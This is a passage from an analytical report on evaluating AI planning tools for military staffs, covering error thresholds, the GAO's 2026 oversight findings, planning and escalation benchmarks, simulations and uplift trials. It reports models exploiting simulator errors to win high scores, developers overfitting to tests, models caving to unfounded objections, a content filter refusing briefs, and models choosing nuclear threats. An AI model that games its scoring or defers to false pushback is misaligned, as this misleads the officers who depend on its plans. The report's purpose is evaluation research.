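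The 10% limit for summaries assumes that officers catch 80% of serious errors by reading the cited passage, and that the headquarters can tolerate an uncaught serious error in 2% of summaries (0.02 / 0.2 = 0.10). For strike options, the headquarters tolerates only 0.1% and its officers catch 90% of serious errors, so the limit is 1% (0.001 / 0.1). By the rule in the previous section, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below the limit takes 29 independent trials without a failure for summaries and 299 for strike options. A model that was 97% reliable at both jobs would meet the standard for summaries but not the one for strike options.

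The strike threshold depends heavily on how many errors the human check catches. If tired officers catch only half the errors, the threshold falls to 0.2%, which takes 1,497 trials to test. If the headquarters adds ordinary software that checks range, fuel and weather, and the combined check catches 98% of errors, the threshold rises to 5% and 59 trials are enough.

Testers would then have to show with 95% confidence that the checks catch at least 98% of errors, which takes 149 planted errors with none missed. But planting an error in an existing plan takes much less work than writing a new scenario, so improving the checks may be the easiest way to get a strike planner approved. The planted errors must resemble the ones the model makes. Also, because the argument now rests on two claims, each shown with 95% confidence, confidence that both are true could be as low as 90%.

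Even when a tool only criticises plans that humans have written, officers may do less checking of their own, and testing the model by itself would not reveal this. Suppose officers working alone find 70% of the flaws in a plan and the tool finds 60%. If the officers read as carefully as before and the two miss flaws independently, together they find 88%. If the officers relax and find only 20% themselves, the total falls to 68%, slightly worse than without the tool.

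### The AI Readiness Framework

In June 2025 Browne and Bailey proposed an AI Readiness Framework to supplement the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technical maturity, known as technology readiness levels. The framework adds five criteria:

- alignment, or whether the system's behaviour fits the commander's goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement
- justified confidence, or whether test results support trusting it
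- governance, which covers oversight, version control, monitoring and a way to shut the system down
- data readiness, or whether the training and test data suit the task
- human readiness, which covers training, procedures and how well users' trust matches the system's real performance

Each criterion sets a minimum standard, and a system that meets all five is fully ready, the equivalent of level 9. However, the framework has no numerical scale, no rule for combining the five judgements and no general pass mark. Browne and Bailey say that a system with a 10% rate of invented or nonsensical outputs would not be ready, but they don't derive an acceptable rate. They would let a force with an urgent need deploy a system that only partly meets a criterion, if leaders know about the shortfall and reduce the risk. In other cases, a low score on a criterion such as alignment should block deployment.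 Two review boards could therefore reach opposite decisions on the same evidence.

Several of the judgements depend on the intended use. In one of the paper's examples, whether a 5% error rate is tolerable depends on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations. In another, a drone's vision system trained on summer images would rate poorly for winter operations. Browne and Bailey also suggest a lighter process for low-risk systems such as logistics tools, and having an independent team carry out the assessments. These points fit well with approving each use separately, and a use-case assessment could supply the missing thresholds.

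The framework remains unproven. Its authors report no trial on a real system, and they base their claim to demonstrate its feasibility on existing tools and practices that could support each criterion. A sensible trial would have two teams separately rate the same ten systems, to see whether they agree, and then check whether the ratings predict operational test results.

### What GAO found in October 2026

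GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report to Congress dated 14 October 2026, is the best public evidence on how the Pentagon assesses individual uses of AI. It examines "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy while adopting it faster. Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. They thought the true total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

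GAO defines a use case as "a specific scenario where AI is employed" and gives Maven as an example. For a use-case assessment, however, Maven has several uses, because directing an analyst to an unusual image carries much less risk than recommending a target. The number of uses to assess is therefore probably well above 378.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one selected case. The ten were the department's five military services, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The cases included automatic target recognition, surveillance processing and tools for tactical decisions. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes some of the survey's wording.

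| Subject | Answers from the ten officials |
| --- | --- |
| Requirements "aligned with Responsible AI tenets" | Four said that theirs were not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven said yes, and three said they "don't know" |
| Whether the office had "identified risk(s)" with use "in an operational environment" | Six said yes, and four said no |

The tenets are six principles in a 2021 memo that encourage, among other things, verification and real-time monitoring. EconoTimes makes a stronger claim than NPR about the answers on requirements, reporting that in four cases no requirements matched the tenets. Either way, the answers don't show that the four systems work badly. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage and that the memo was not a formal department instruction. GAO also cautioned that ten selected cases can't represent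 the whole department.

The four offices that had identified no operational risks are arguably more worrying than the six that had. Almost any military use of AI has some risk, so an office that lists none may not have looked carefully enough, although a very early project may not have assessed its risks yet. The uncertainty about monitoring matters because an office that doesn't monitor a tool is unlikely to notice when it should withdraw approval.

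Other answers were more encouraging. All ten offices had taken at least one step to apply the tenet on governance. Nine had written oversight bodies into guidance or begun to, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) mentions two obstacles from the survey. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that companies revealed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models.

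Coordination also lapsed when the Responsible AI Working Council, the services' main forum for sharing methods, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems that collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, was building its own oversight structure and had trouble getting information about other services' practices. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

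The division that supports this work had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials doubted it would fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were incomplete. About 55% were complete, against a target of 76% for the 2025 fiscal year (Bureaucracy Times, *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI office had counted finished tasks but had no measure of whether they made the department's use of AI more responsible.

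GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The department agreed with both but had carried out neither by 22 October. In a separate review of federal AI purchases, GAO found that the department's policies did not require officials to collect lessons learned, so they could lose useful contract terms on testing from one purchase to the next.

### Grouping uses by consequence

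A general-purpose language model has thousands of possible uses, and an armed force that assessed each one separately would never finish. Delay also carries risks. According to NPR, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

Forces can reduce the amount of testing by grouping uses by the worst harm an uncaught error could plausibly do. One group might cover searching, summarising and drafting, where mistakes mostly waste time. Another might cover advice on plans that staff will still write and review themselves, and a third, stricter group might cover anything that could directly affect the use of force. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, draws a similar line by requiring human approval before any recommendation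 that could affect operational or weapon systems takes effect. A force could use the same line to decide which uses need a field test.

The workload looks manageable if uses are grouped. If 300 of the 378 reported uses are low-risk and take half a day each to assess, 60 take ten working days each, and 18 take sixty each, the total is 1,830 working days. That is about a year's work for eight people, not including testing. The Pentagon leaves most of this work to the military services, so its central division would not have to supply all eight, but it would struggle to check the results with three people.

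The group can determine the number of trials, the independence of the scorers and the rank of the officer who approves the use, but not the test scenarios. Planning convoy routes around floods and around minefields might belong to the same group, but a tool that has passed tests involving floods still has to be tested on minefields.

Users can also move from one group of uses to another without noticing. An officer who asks for a summary of doctrine on striking air defences may then paste in a list of radar sites and ask which to hit first. Denying the doctrine assistant access to the target database would make this harder, but the officer could still type in the list. The headquarters would also need to review a sample of requests and either block the new use or assess it as strike planning.

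## How far can benchmarks and simulations replace field tests?

Benchmarks can cheaply identify planning tools that are too weak to buy, and simulations can represent wars that no exercise could stage. Neither can establish that an ordinary staff will accomplish its mission with the tool. No public study appears to have checked whether scores on any military planning benchmark predict performance in the field. A force could check this by testing five tools on both a benchmark and an exercise, then comparing the rankings. If the scores were unrelated to field performance, the two rankings would match exactly by chance only 1 time in 120.

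### Grading a plan that has no single right answer

Two good staffs can write different plans for the same mission, so a benchmark can't grade a plan by comparing it with a single reference answer. *MA-Bench*, published by Scale AI and Data Machines in October 2026, uses a checklist instead. Each of its ten invented crises comes with ten to twelve documents, such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes, some of them incomplete or contradictory. The model being tested writes a mission analysis of up to 3,000 words, and a second language model checks the analysis against 74 to 170 requirements that planning experts wrote for that crisis.

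The best of 20 models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the checklist right. Overall, the models included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that combined several facts, and 33% of those they had to infer. About six in ten failures were omissions. The models were particularly weak at anticipating what the commander would need to know and decide later. An officer reviewing a draft from one of these models should therefore spend much of the review looking for omissions.

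It is harder to judge whether 62% is good, because the benchmark includes no human briefs for comparison. A planning team takes a week or more to write one, and an average staff might score higher or lower. The score also depends on the benchmark's rules. Removing the word limit raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 out of 1, which is as large as the gap between Claude Opus 5 and the weaker Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Fable 5.1 lost marks because its content filter cut off nine briefs in two of the crises. That would be a serious fault in a headquarters, but it is weak evidence of how well the model plans.

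Mission analysis also comes before anyone proposes a course of action. A model could describe a crisis accurately and then propose a plan that sends aircraft beyond their range. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, found that Donovan, a generative AI system, lacked computational and geospatial reasoning. A test of written analysis can easily miss such weaknesses.

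### When experts disagree

Four trained planners graded the same 190 checklist items for *MA-Bench*, and split two against two on 26 of them. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.42. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two planners each fail two-thirds of the items, they will agree on about 56% of them by chance. A kappa of 0.42 then means they agree on about 74% and disagree on roughly one item in four.

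The graders were judging only whether a brief contained a particular point. Experts would probably disagree more about whether a whole plan is sound. A buyer who demands a score of 95% from graders like these may be setting a standard that no plan could reliably meet, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

The judge model agreed with the majority of the planners about as well as could be expected (kappa 0.54), but much less on the most serious errors (kappa 0.21). The graders' notes suggest that the wording confused them, because a "pass" on those items meant that the mistake was present. A rule that rejects a tool for a single error of this kind would depend on the least reliable part of the scoring, so at least two people should check every verdict on these items.

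Experts sometimes disagree about the right plan even when the test question is clearly worded. If half of them would strike a bridge and the other half would leave it standing for their own forces to advance across, the test should accept either plan and check whether the tool explained its choice.

### Keeping test data from the developer

Everything in *MA-Bench* is now public, including the crises and the checklists. None of it was on the internet when the models were tested, but later models may have been trained on the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Publication does let outsiders check the scoring, which is especially useful because Scale AI also sells planning software.

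A developer can also fit a tool to a test whose contents the developer has never seen, by submitting many versions and keeping the one with the best score. Part of that score is luck. An independent tester should therefore limit the number of attempts and reserve a second set of scenarios for the developer's final choice.

Test questions are hard to keep secret when the model runs on the vendor's computers, since every question passes through them. A force with sensitive scenarios needs to run the model on a network it controls. Vendors often keep their data secret too. Seif and colleagues point out that companies may hold training and test data that the Pentagon can't obtain, while the Pentagon has mission data that it can't share with them. Government testers may then be unable to tell whether their scenarios resemble the training data.

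Developers still need to learn what went wrong. Testers can publish the scoring rules and a few sample scenarios beforehand, release the scenarios the tool failed afterwards, and write new ones for the next test. This takes expert time in every round, which is probably why so many benchmarks become outdated.

The FAS policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon lead benchmarking itself instead of relying on vendors, and test models before awarding contracts. A buyer has far more influence over a vendor before signing a contract than after.

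### The War College's oral examination

Senior officers at the US Army War College study for ten months and take an oral examination after finishing their core classes. In early 2026, the college's staff gave the same examination to four commercial models in a pilot called MilBench. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes the results.

Three panels totaling eight examiners questioned each model aloud. They chose two or three questions from the official list of twelve and followed up as they would with a student. The models had none of the college's course materials. Examiners graded integration of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication, each on the same scale used for officers.

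| Model | Average grade (maximum 4.33) | Letter equivalent | Category grades given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 | A | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 | B+ | 15 |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 | B+ | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 | B+ | 13 |

All four models passed overall, although ChatGPT received at least one B-minus, a failing grade for a single category. Six of the eight examiners rated the models' overall performance average or better compared with graduating students.

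Boyce and colleagues calculate a probability of less than one in 1,000 that Claude's lead was due to chance. Their test treats each category grade as independent, but three grades from one examiner for the same conversation are not. With the correction for repeated trials from an earlier section and an assumed correlation of 0.5, Claude's 16 grades from three panels carry about as much information as five independent grades. Claude came top with every panel. If the four models were equally good, one of them would come top with all three panels about one time in 16, though this calculation ignores the size of the lead. Claude was probably the best examinee, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

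The examiners also knew that they were talking to AI systems. One gave grades in the A range and then described the models in a survey as below average to failing. Another, John Nagl, was a co-author of the study, and Claude happened to name him as a key thinker on counterinsurgency while he was on the panel. Boyce and colleagues suggest having examiners grade anonymous transcripts in future. This would address the problem of examiners knowing that they are grading AI, but not Nagl's conflict of interest.

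### Does the same grade mean the same ability?

Doing well in an examination can be evidence of a broader ability when the two usually go together. An officer who can discuss deterrence for an hour has normally spent two decades leading units, writing orders and seeing plans go wrong. The college also has ten months of other evidence about each student, and the oral examination counts for less than a tenth of the final grade. A language model can learn to discuss deterrence from text alone, so its A shows that it can discuss strategy well but is much weaker evidence that it could run a planning staff.

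All four models tended to back down when an examiner challenged them in follow-up questions, whether or not they had a good answer. Students do this too, but it could be a serious weakness in a planning tool, since commanders often test a sound plan by attacking it. A tester could measure the tendency by raising false objections to correct plans and counting how often the tool abandons those plans. The models' answers also got worse during the sessions, most noticeably Gemini's, though part of its decline was in the quality of its synthetic voice.

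Boyce and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge the examination tests but can't replicate an officer's judgement. The first claim follows from the grades. The second may be true, but a test of knowledge can't show whether the models have such judgement. Their better evidence comes from a War College wargame that Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) cover in *AI Command and Staff*. In the game, an AI system failed to direct planners towards Taiwan, a critical factor that was absent from its scenario data.

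Comparing benchmarks gives a hint of how far scores on one test carry over to another. The version of Claude that led MilBench also had the highest average on the tactical problems set by Li and colleagues. On *MA-Bench*, a later Claude and a later Grok were too close to separate, at 0.51 and 0.54. Claude may have lacked a clear lead there because the models had changed between versions or because the tests reward different skills.

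### Benchmarks of escalation

Some benchmarks measure what models tend to recommend rather than whether their answers are right. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, a project by CSIS and Scale AI, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, then swapped different countries into them to produce 66,473 questions. Seven models from 2024 answered by choosing from two or three options.

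CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, an online dashboard, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time and a small Llama 3.1 model about 45% when the only options were to use force or not. Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the models more likely to choose force when given those two options, but it usually chose to threaten force when that was a third option. So part of a model's apparent tendency to use force came from the options it was given. Models also recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

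Those scores are out of date because the developers have replaced the models. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), much the same team, tested eight later models on 151 scenarios. They asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses. In a crisis, the share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats.

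The repeated runs are the most useful part for anyone buying a planning tool. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff that asked a question only once would not know whether the answer would change if they asked again. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

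Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). This could reflect real differences in doctrine or a bias in the training text, and the study doesn't show which. No human experts answered the questions either. A commander can use such results to see which options a model favors, but would need a separate standard to judge whether it favors them too often.

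### The proposed Defense Benchmarking Suite

In December 2025 CSIS proposed a Defense Benchmarking Suite, a collection of military tests that universities, companies and government would build together. It would include realistic test environments, common scoring rules, a repository of competing benchmarks, and uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without the tool.

CSIS argues that the need is great because only about 2% of benchmark studies concern defence. The figure comes from what CSIS calls a "simple search" of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. The search found 54 benchmark studies of language models in 2022 and 8,208 in 2025. If the 2% applies to the 2025 total, it amounts to about 160 papers. The count can't include classified tests or companies' unpublished tests, and different search terms could change it considerably.

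Most of the defence papers deal with cyberattacks and biosecurity, which leaves few on planning. That matters more than their small share of the total, since 160 good tests of military planning would be plenty. *MA-Bench* and the nuclear benchmark have since filled some of the gap in planning, but both consist of written questions, and neither has an opponent who responds to the answers.

### Three kinds of simulation

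Simulations can supply that opponent. In a constructive simulation, software controls both sides, so a computer can run the same battle thousands of times overnight. In a human-in-the-loop simulation, people make the decisions while software moves the aircraft, as in the DASH experiments. A mixed live exercise adds real forces. For example, a few crews might fly while their headquarters also commands dozens of simulated aircraft and faces simulated missiles. Each step towards live forces makes the test more realistic but allows fewer repetitions.

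Wargames between language models are constructive simulations. An early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), had eight AI agents make foreign-policy decisions and scored how far they escalated. In *AI Arms and Influence*, from February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers.

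Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only two of six when there was one. GPT-5.2 went from no wins in four to six in eight. A tester who had run only the open-ended games would have ranked the models wrongly for a crisis with a time limit. (The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.)

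The simulator's rules also affected the results. To imitate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war, both times because this rule had escalated a choice that was already extreme. Judging by outcomes alone would therefore overstate the escalation GPT-5.2 chose. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war.

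### How a planner can exploit a simulator's errors

A mistake in a simulator does much more damage when a tool searches for the highest simulated score. Suppose the strike planner can choose among 1,000 plans, and the simulator omits the enemy missiles guarding one mountain pass. It gives the ten plans that fly through the pass a 95% chance of success, when the real figure is 30%. It scores the other 990 correctly, and none of them has more than an 80% chance, so the planner chooses one of the ten that fly through the pass.

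The planner will always choose a plan that flies through the pass, because those ten plans have the highest scores, whereas an officer picking at random would choose one of them only one time in 100. Yet an ordinary accuracy check would make the simulator look excellent, because it overestimates success by an average of only 0.65 percentage points across all 1,000 plans.

The tool can exploit the erroneous pass without detecting the error, just by comparing many plans and keeping the one that scores best. This can also happen during development, if engineers train the tool in the simulator or keep whichever version wins the most simulated battles. A language model that has never had feedback from the simulator is much less likely to find such errors.

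Like any scoring rule, a simulator can also reward the wrong objective. Li and colleagues warn that tools rewarded for enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat the mistakes of attrition warfare.

Testers can check whether a tool is exploiting simulator errors by scoring its highest-ranked plans in a second simulator that a different team built, and by having officers examine plans with surprisingly high scores. Comparing simulated and live results is a better check. If human plans succeed 75% of the time in the simulator and 72% in the field, while the tool's plans fall from 90% to 65%, the tool has probably been exploiting errors, and the staff's plans are better despite their lower simulator scores.

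### Validating a simulator for a purpose

No simulator is accurate about everything, so testers validate each one for a stated purpose. They write down what the simulator must predict and how large an error they can accept. They then collect field data under known conditions, run the simulator under the same conditions, and compare the results. They must not reuse data that they tuned the simulator to fit, for the same reason that a developer should not see the test questions.

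Whether a simulator is valid depends on what it is used for. Suppose that in 20 live flights, aircraft reach their targets an average of three minutes later than the simulator predicted. That error is acceptable if the headquarters schedules strikes half an hour apart, but not if one aircraft has to destroy a radar two minutes before the bombers arrive, because the bombers could get there first.

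Field data validate a simulator only for the conditions in which they were collected. Flights in clear weather, for example, can't validate it for storms. The simulator also needs checking again after a new missile is introduced or the software changes. Because a planning tool tends to favour unusual plans, some live trials should use the plans it recommends, not just the ones that crews fly routinely.

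Enemy behaviour is the hardest part of a simulation to validate. Engineers can measure how far an aircraft flies on a tank of fuel, but nobody has field data on what an enemy commander will decide in a war that hasn't happened. Experienced officers playing the enemy will make more varied choices than a script would, but they may share the planners' assumptions. The advocacy group ARI says the Pentagon doesn't systematically study the effects of its wargames, and warns of "negative learning", in which players take false lessons from an imperfect exercise.

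### What only a simulation can show

Field tests also have gaps. No range can stage a missile attack on fifty air bases, the loss of most satellites in an afternoon, or a nuclear crisis. Safety rules prevent crews from flying as they would under fire. If a force uses its secret jammer in an open exercise, a foreign satellite may record the signal. A secure simulation can include all of these, and can rerun the same hour with one condition changed to see how it affects the outcome.

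Evaluators can also use simulation to study harmful choices that no field test could let a tool carry out. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* had models act as agents in simulated conflicts lasting several turns and measured how often they chose civilian targets, or targets with both civilian and military uses.

Events like these can usually be tested only in an imperfect simulation. Even a simulation that nobody can validate is useful if it finds a failure that officers recognise as plausible. If the strike planner keeps sending tankers to a base that has just lost its runway, the developer should fix that fault whether or not the simulated war is realistic. Successes in such a simulation deserve much less trust.

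### Which method answers which question

Benchmarks and simulations can help testers decide how to use the more expensive field tests. Testers might use a benchmark to narrow twelve candidate tools to three, then run ten thousand simulated battles to find the few conditions in which those three do worst. They would stage as many of those conditions as they safely could in the field, along with some ordinary missions to see how the tools perform in routine work.

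| Question | Benchmark | Simulation | Field test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the tool find and combine facts in staff documents? | Yes, if the developer hasn't seen the test | Possible, but rarely needed | Too expensive for this alone |
| Does it give the same answer twice? | Yes, by repeating each question | Yes | Only for a few cases |
| Is the new version worse than the old one? | Quickly, on the tasks included | Yes, in identical battles | Slowly, with few trials |
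| Would its plans work against an enemy who reacts? | No | Within the conditions validated, and only against the enemy it represents | Yes, against the opposing force present |
| How does it cope with rare, dangerous or secret events? | Only on paper | Best method available, but hard to validate | Seldom |
| Can an ordinary staff accomplish its mission with the tool? | No | Partly, with real users at the desks | Yes, in the conditions tested |
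| Is the simulator accurate enough for this purpose? | No | Not by itself | Yes, by supplying data for comparison |

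## How can a tool be tested together with the people who use it?

Testers should treat the staff and the tool as one unit, because a score for the software alone leaves out what officers do with its output. Officers may approve a flawed plan, reject a good one, or spend so long checking that the tool saves no time. Testers can give comparable staffs similar missions, some with the tool and some without, and compare the plans the staffs approve. The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing AI lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas where testing is critical.

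### Trust that rises and trust that tracks accuracy

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. An officer might approve a bad plan because the tool recommended it, or overlook a new radar because the tool raised no alert. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgement. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

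People's trust in a tool is calibrated if they rely on it when it is right and not when it is wrong. For example, officers might review the strike planner's options over a month.

| | Sound options accepted | Flawed options accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First week | 70% | 30% |
| Fourth week | 95% | 80% |
| Well-calibrated trust | 95% | 10% |

The officers have become much worse at telling good options from bad ones, but a survey in the fourth week would find that their trust had risen, and a vendor might report this as a success. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed the attitudes of war college officers. Surveys of this kind can show what makes officers trust AI, but not whether that trust is warranted.

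Better tools can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The better tool may still be safer overall. For example, if a tool is wrong 10% of the time and officers miss 30% of its errors, 3% of its outputs are uncaught errors. If a better tool is wrong 2% of the time and officers miss 60% of its errors, only 1.2% of its outputs are uncaught errors.

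### What experiments on soldiers have found

In recent military experiments, people deferred blindly to AI less than many had feared. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants had up to ten seconds to judge whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. When the AI was wrong in these trials, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

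Cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5%, against 4.6% for an adviser still in testing). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust. However, the experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. It was sensible for the cadets to rely more on an adviser described as extensively tested, but doing so helps only when the description is true.

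The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That probably overstates their aversion, because the count seems to include trials in which the person already agreed with the AI. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier trials each would have received advice about 524 times. The analysis covers 516 trials, so it probably excluded few, if any, cases of agreement.

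*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real targeting tool. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software rather than human intelligence officers. The gap was largest for strikes that would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias. But willingness to approve a strike is different from accuracy, and an explanation that increases approvals is an improvement only if officers should approve the additional strikes.

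In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers in Australia 12 short videos each and asked them whether to shoot. Some videos had labels imitating AI vision software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels significantly changed the officers' decisions. The organisers had warned participants that the labels could be wrong, and participants could usually see for themselves whether a man was carrying a rifle. Officers can't judge a plan's fuel figures at a glance, so they may well defer more to a planning tool.

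*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to planning, run by the simulation company CAE and Britain's defence laboratory. Ten CAE employees defended a simulated site with and without a language model that suggested the next step. When many threats appeared at once, participants investigated 67% of them with the assistant and 84% without it, but resolved about the same share either way (41% and 42%). Eye tracking showed that they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, which left less time to watch the site.

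Most of the assistant's suggestions seemed credible to the researchers, so a test of the suggestions alone would have missed this problem. The experiment was small, and none of the participants had military experience. The models, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, are now old, and the assistant produced a lot of dense text. A current tool with a better display might distract people less.

### Evidence from doctors

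Doctors, like planning staffs, often have to judge advice that they can't verify at a glance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered skin-disease questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer and sources. Accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned only 23 right ones.

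The AI's sources helped physicians when its answer was right but did harm when it was wrong. When physicians had the right answer and the AI had the wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source did. The numbers are small, and the errors that seemed supported may also have been more plausible in other ways. Still, a planning tool that attaches a doctrine reference to every option could make its bad options harder to reject.

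AI advice can also do more harm than good. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 AI-supported judgements about whether a measurement was above or below 25%. In 67 of these, they reversed their initial judgement to match the AI's, correcting 29 errors and introducing 38. Time pressure made the errors from adopting wrong advice larger, but not more frequent.

Human review doesn't always improve on the AI's own work. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with physicians. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnosis. In the second, it improved decisions about patient care but took the physicians more time. In the second and third trials, physicians working with AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone. An uplift study should therefore compare some of the tool's unedited plans with the staff's edited versions, to check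 whether editing makes the plans worse.

### Designing an uplift study

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the term "uplift" does not specify the study design, the quantity measured, or the direction of the effect. Testers should begin by writing down all three. For the strike planner, the main quantity might be the difference in expert scores, out of 100, between the plans that a night-shift staff approves within an hour with the tool and those it approves within an hour without it.

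#### Choosing the users

The participants should be ordinary members of the staffs that will receive the tool, including people who don't like it, and they should get no more training than other units will. Testers should count the results of every staff assigned to use the tool, even one that stops using it. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) found that students at the US Marine Corps staff college used a language model less in the later stages of planning, but that those who kept using it reported better answers. Persistence may have improved their results, or students who got poor answers may have given up. Either way, counting only the persistent users would make the tool look better than it is for the whole staff.

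#### Assigning the tool

In a crossover study, every staff plans once with the tool and once without it, and testers randomly assign each staff to one of four sequences.

| Group | First session | Second session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Scenario A with the tool | Scenario B without it |
| 2 | Scenario A without the tool | Scenario B with it |
| 3 | Scenario B with the tool | Scenario A without it |
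| 4 | Scenario B without the tool | Scenario A with it |

Suppose practice adds ten points to a staff's second score and the tool adds five. If every staff worked unaided first, as in DASH-1, the tool would appear to add 15 points. In the crossover, staffs that start without the tool score 15 points higher with it than without it, while staffs that start with the tool score five points lower with it. These differences average five points, the tool's true effect. The two scenarios should have similar numbers of targets, threats and documents, but any remaining difference in difficulty also cancels out.

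A crossover test, in which each staff plans both with and without the tool, can give misleading results if using the tool changes how a staff plans afterwards. For example, officers who copy the tool's checklist may score higher in a later session without the tool, which would hide part of its benefit. Testers who expect this should give each staff only one condition, but they will need many more staffs. Suppose plan scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and testers want an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more than 70 staffs in total if each staff had only one condition, but only about 20 in a crossover if a staff's two scores have a correlation of 0.5.

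#### Judging the plans

A clerk should put every plan into the same short format so that the judges can't tell which ones involved AI, since a language model's style can be recognisable even without a name. Testers can check whether this worked by asking the judges to guess. If half the plans involved AI and the judges guess right about half the time, the format hid the AI's involvement well.

The scoring rule must also allow the tool's plan to score higher than the humans' plan. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a trial in which 14 students at a US Army college formed the human staff and two students ran the AI agents. The AI brief scored 60% for equivalence, on a scale where 100% meant an exact match with the human brief. The article says the AI's mission statement was clearer than the humans', but under this rule any difference from the human brief, even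 an improvement, could lower the score.

#### Planting errors

Good tools make too few errors for testers to learn how well people catch them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. At that rate, a staff that reviewed 40 options would see about one error. Testers can therefore add known errors to the tool's output, such as assigning an infrared weapon to a target under cloud. They should also put similar errors into drafts by junior officers, to see whether the staff checks the tool's work less carefully than people's work.

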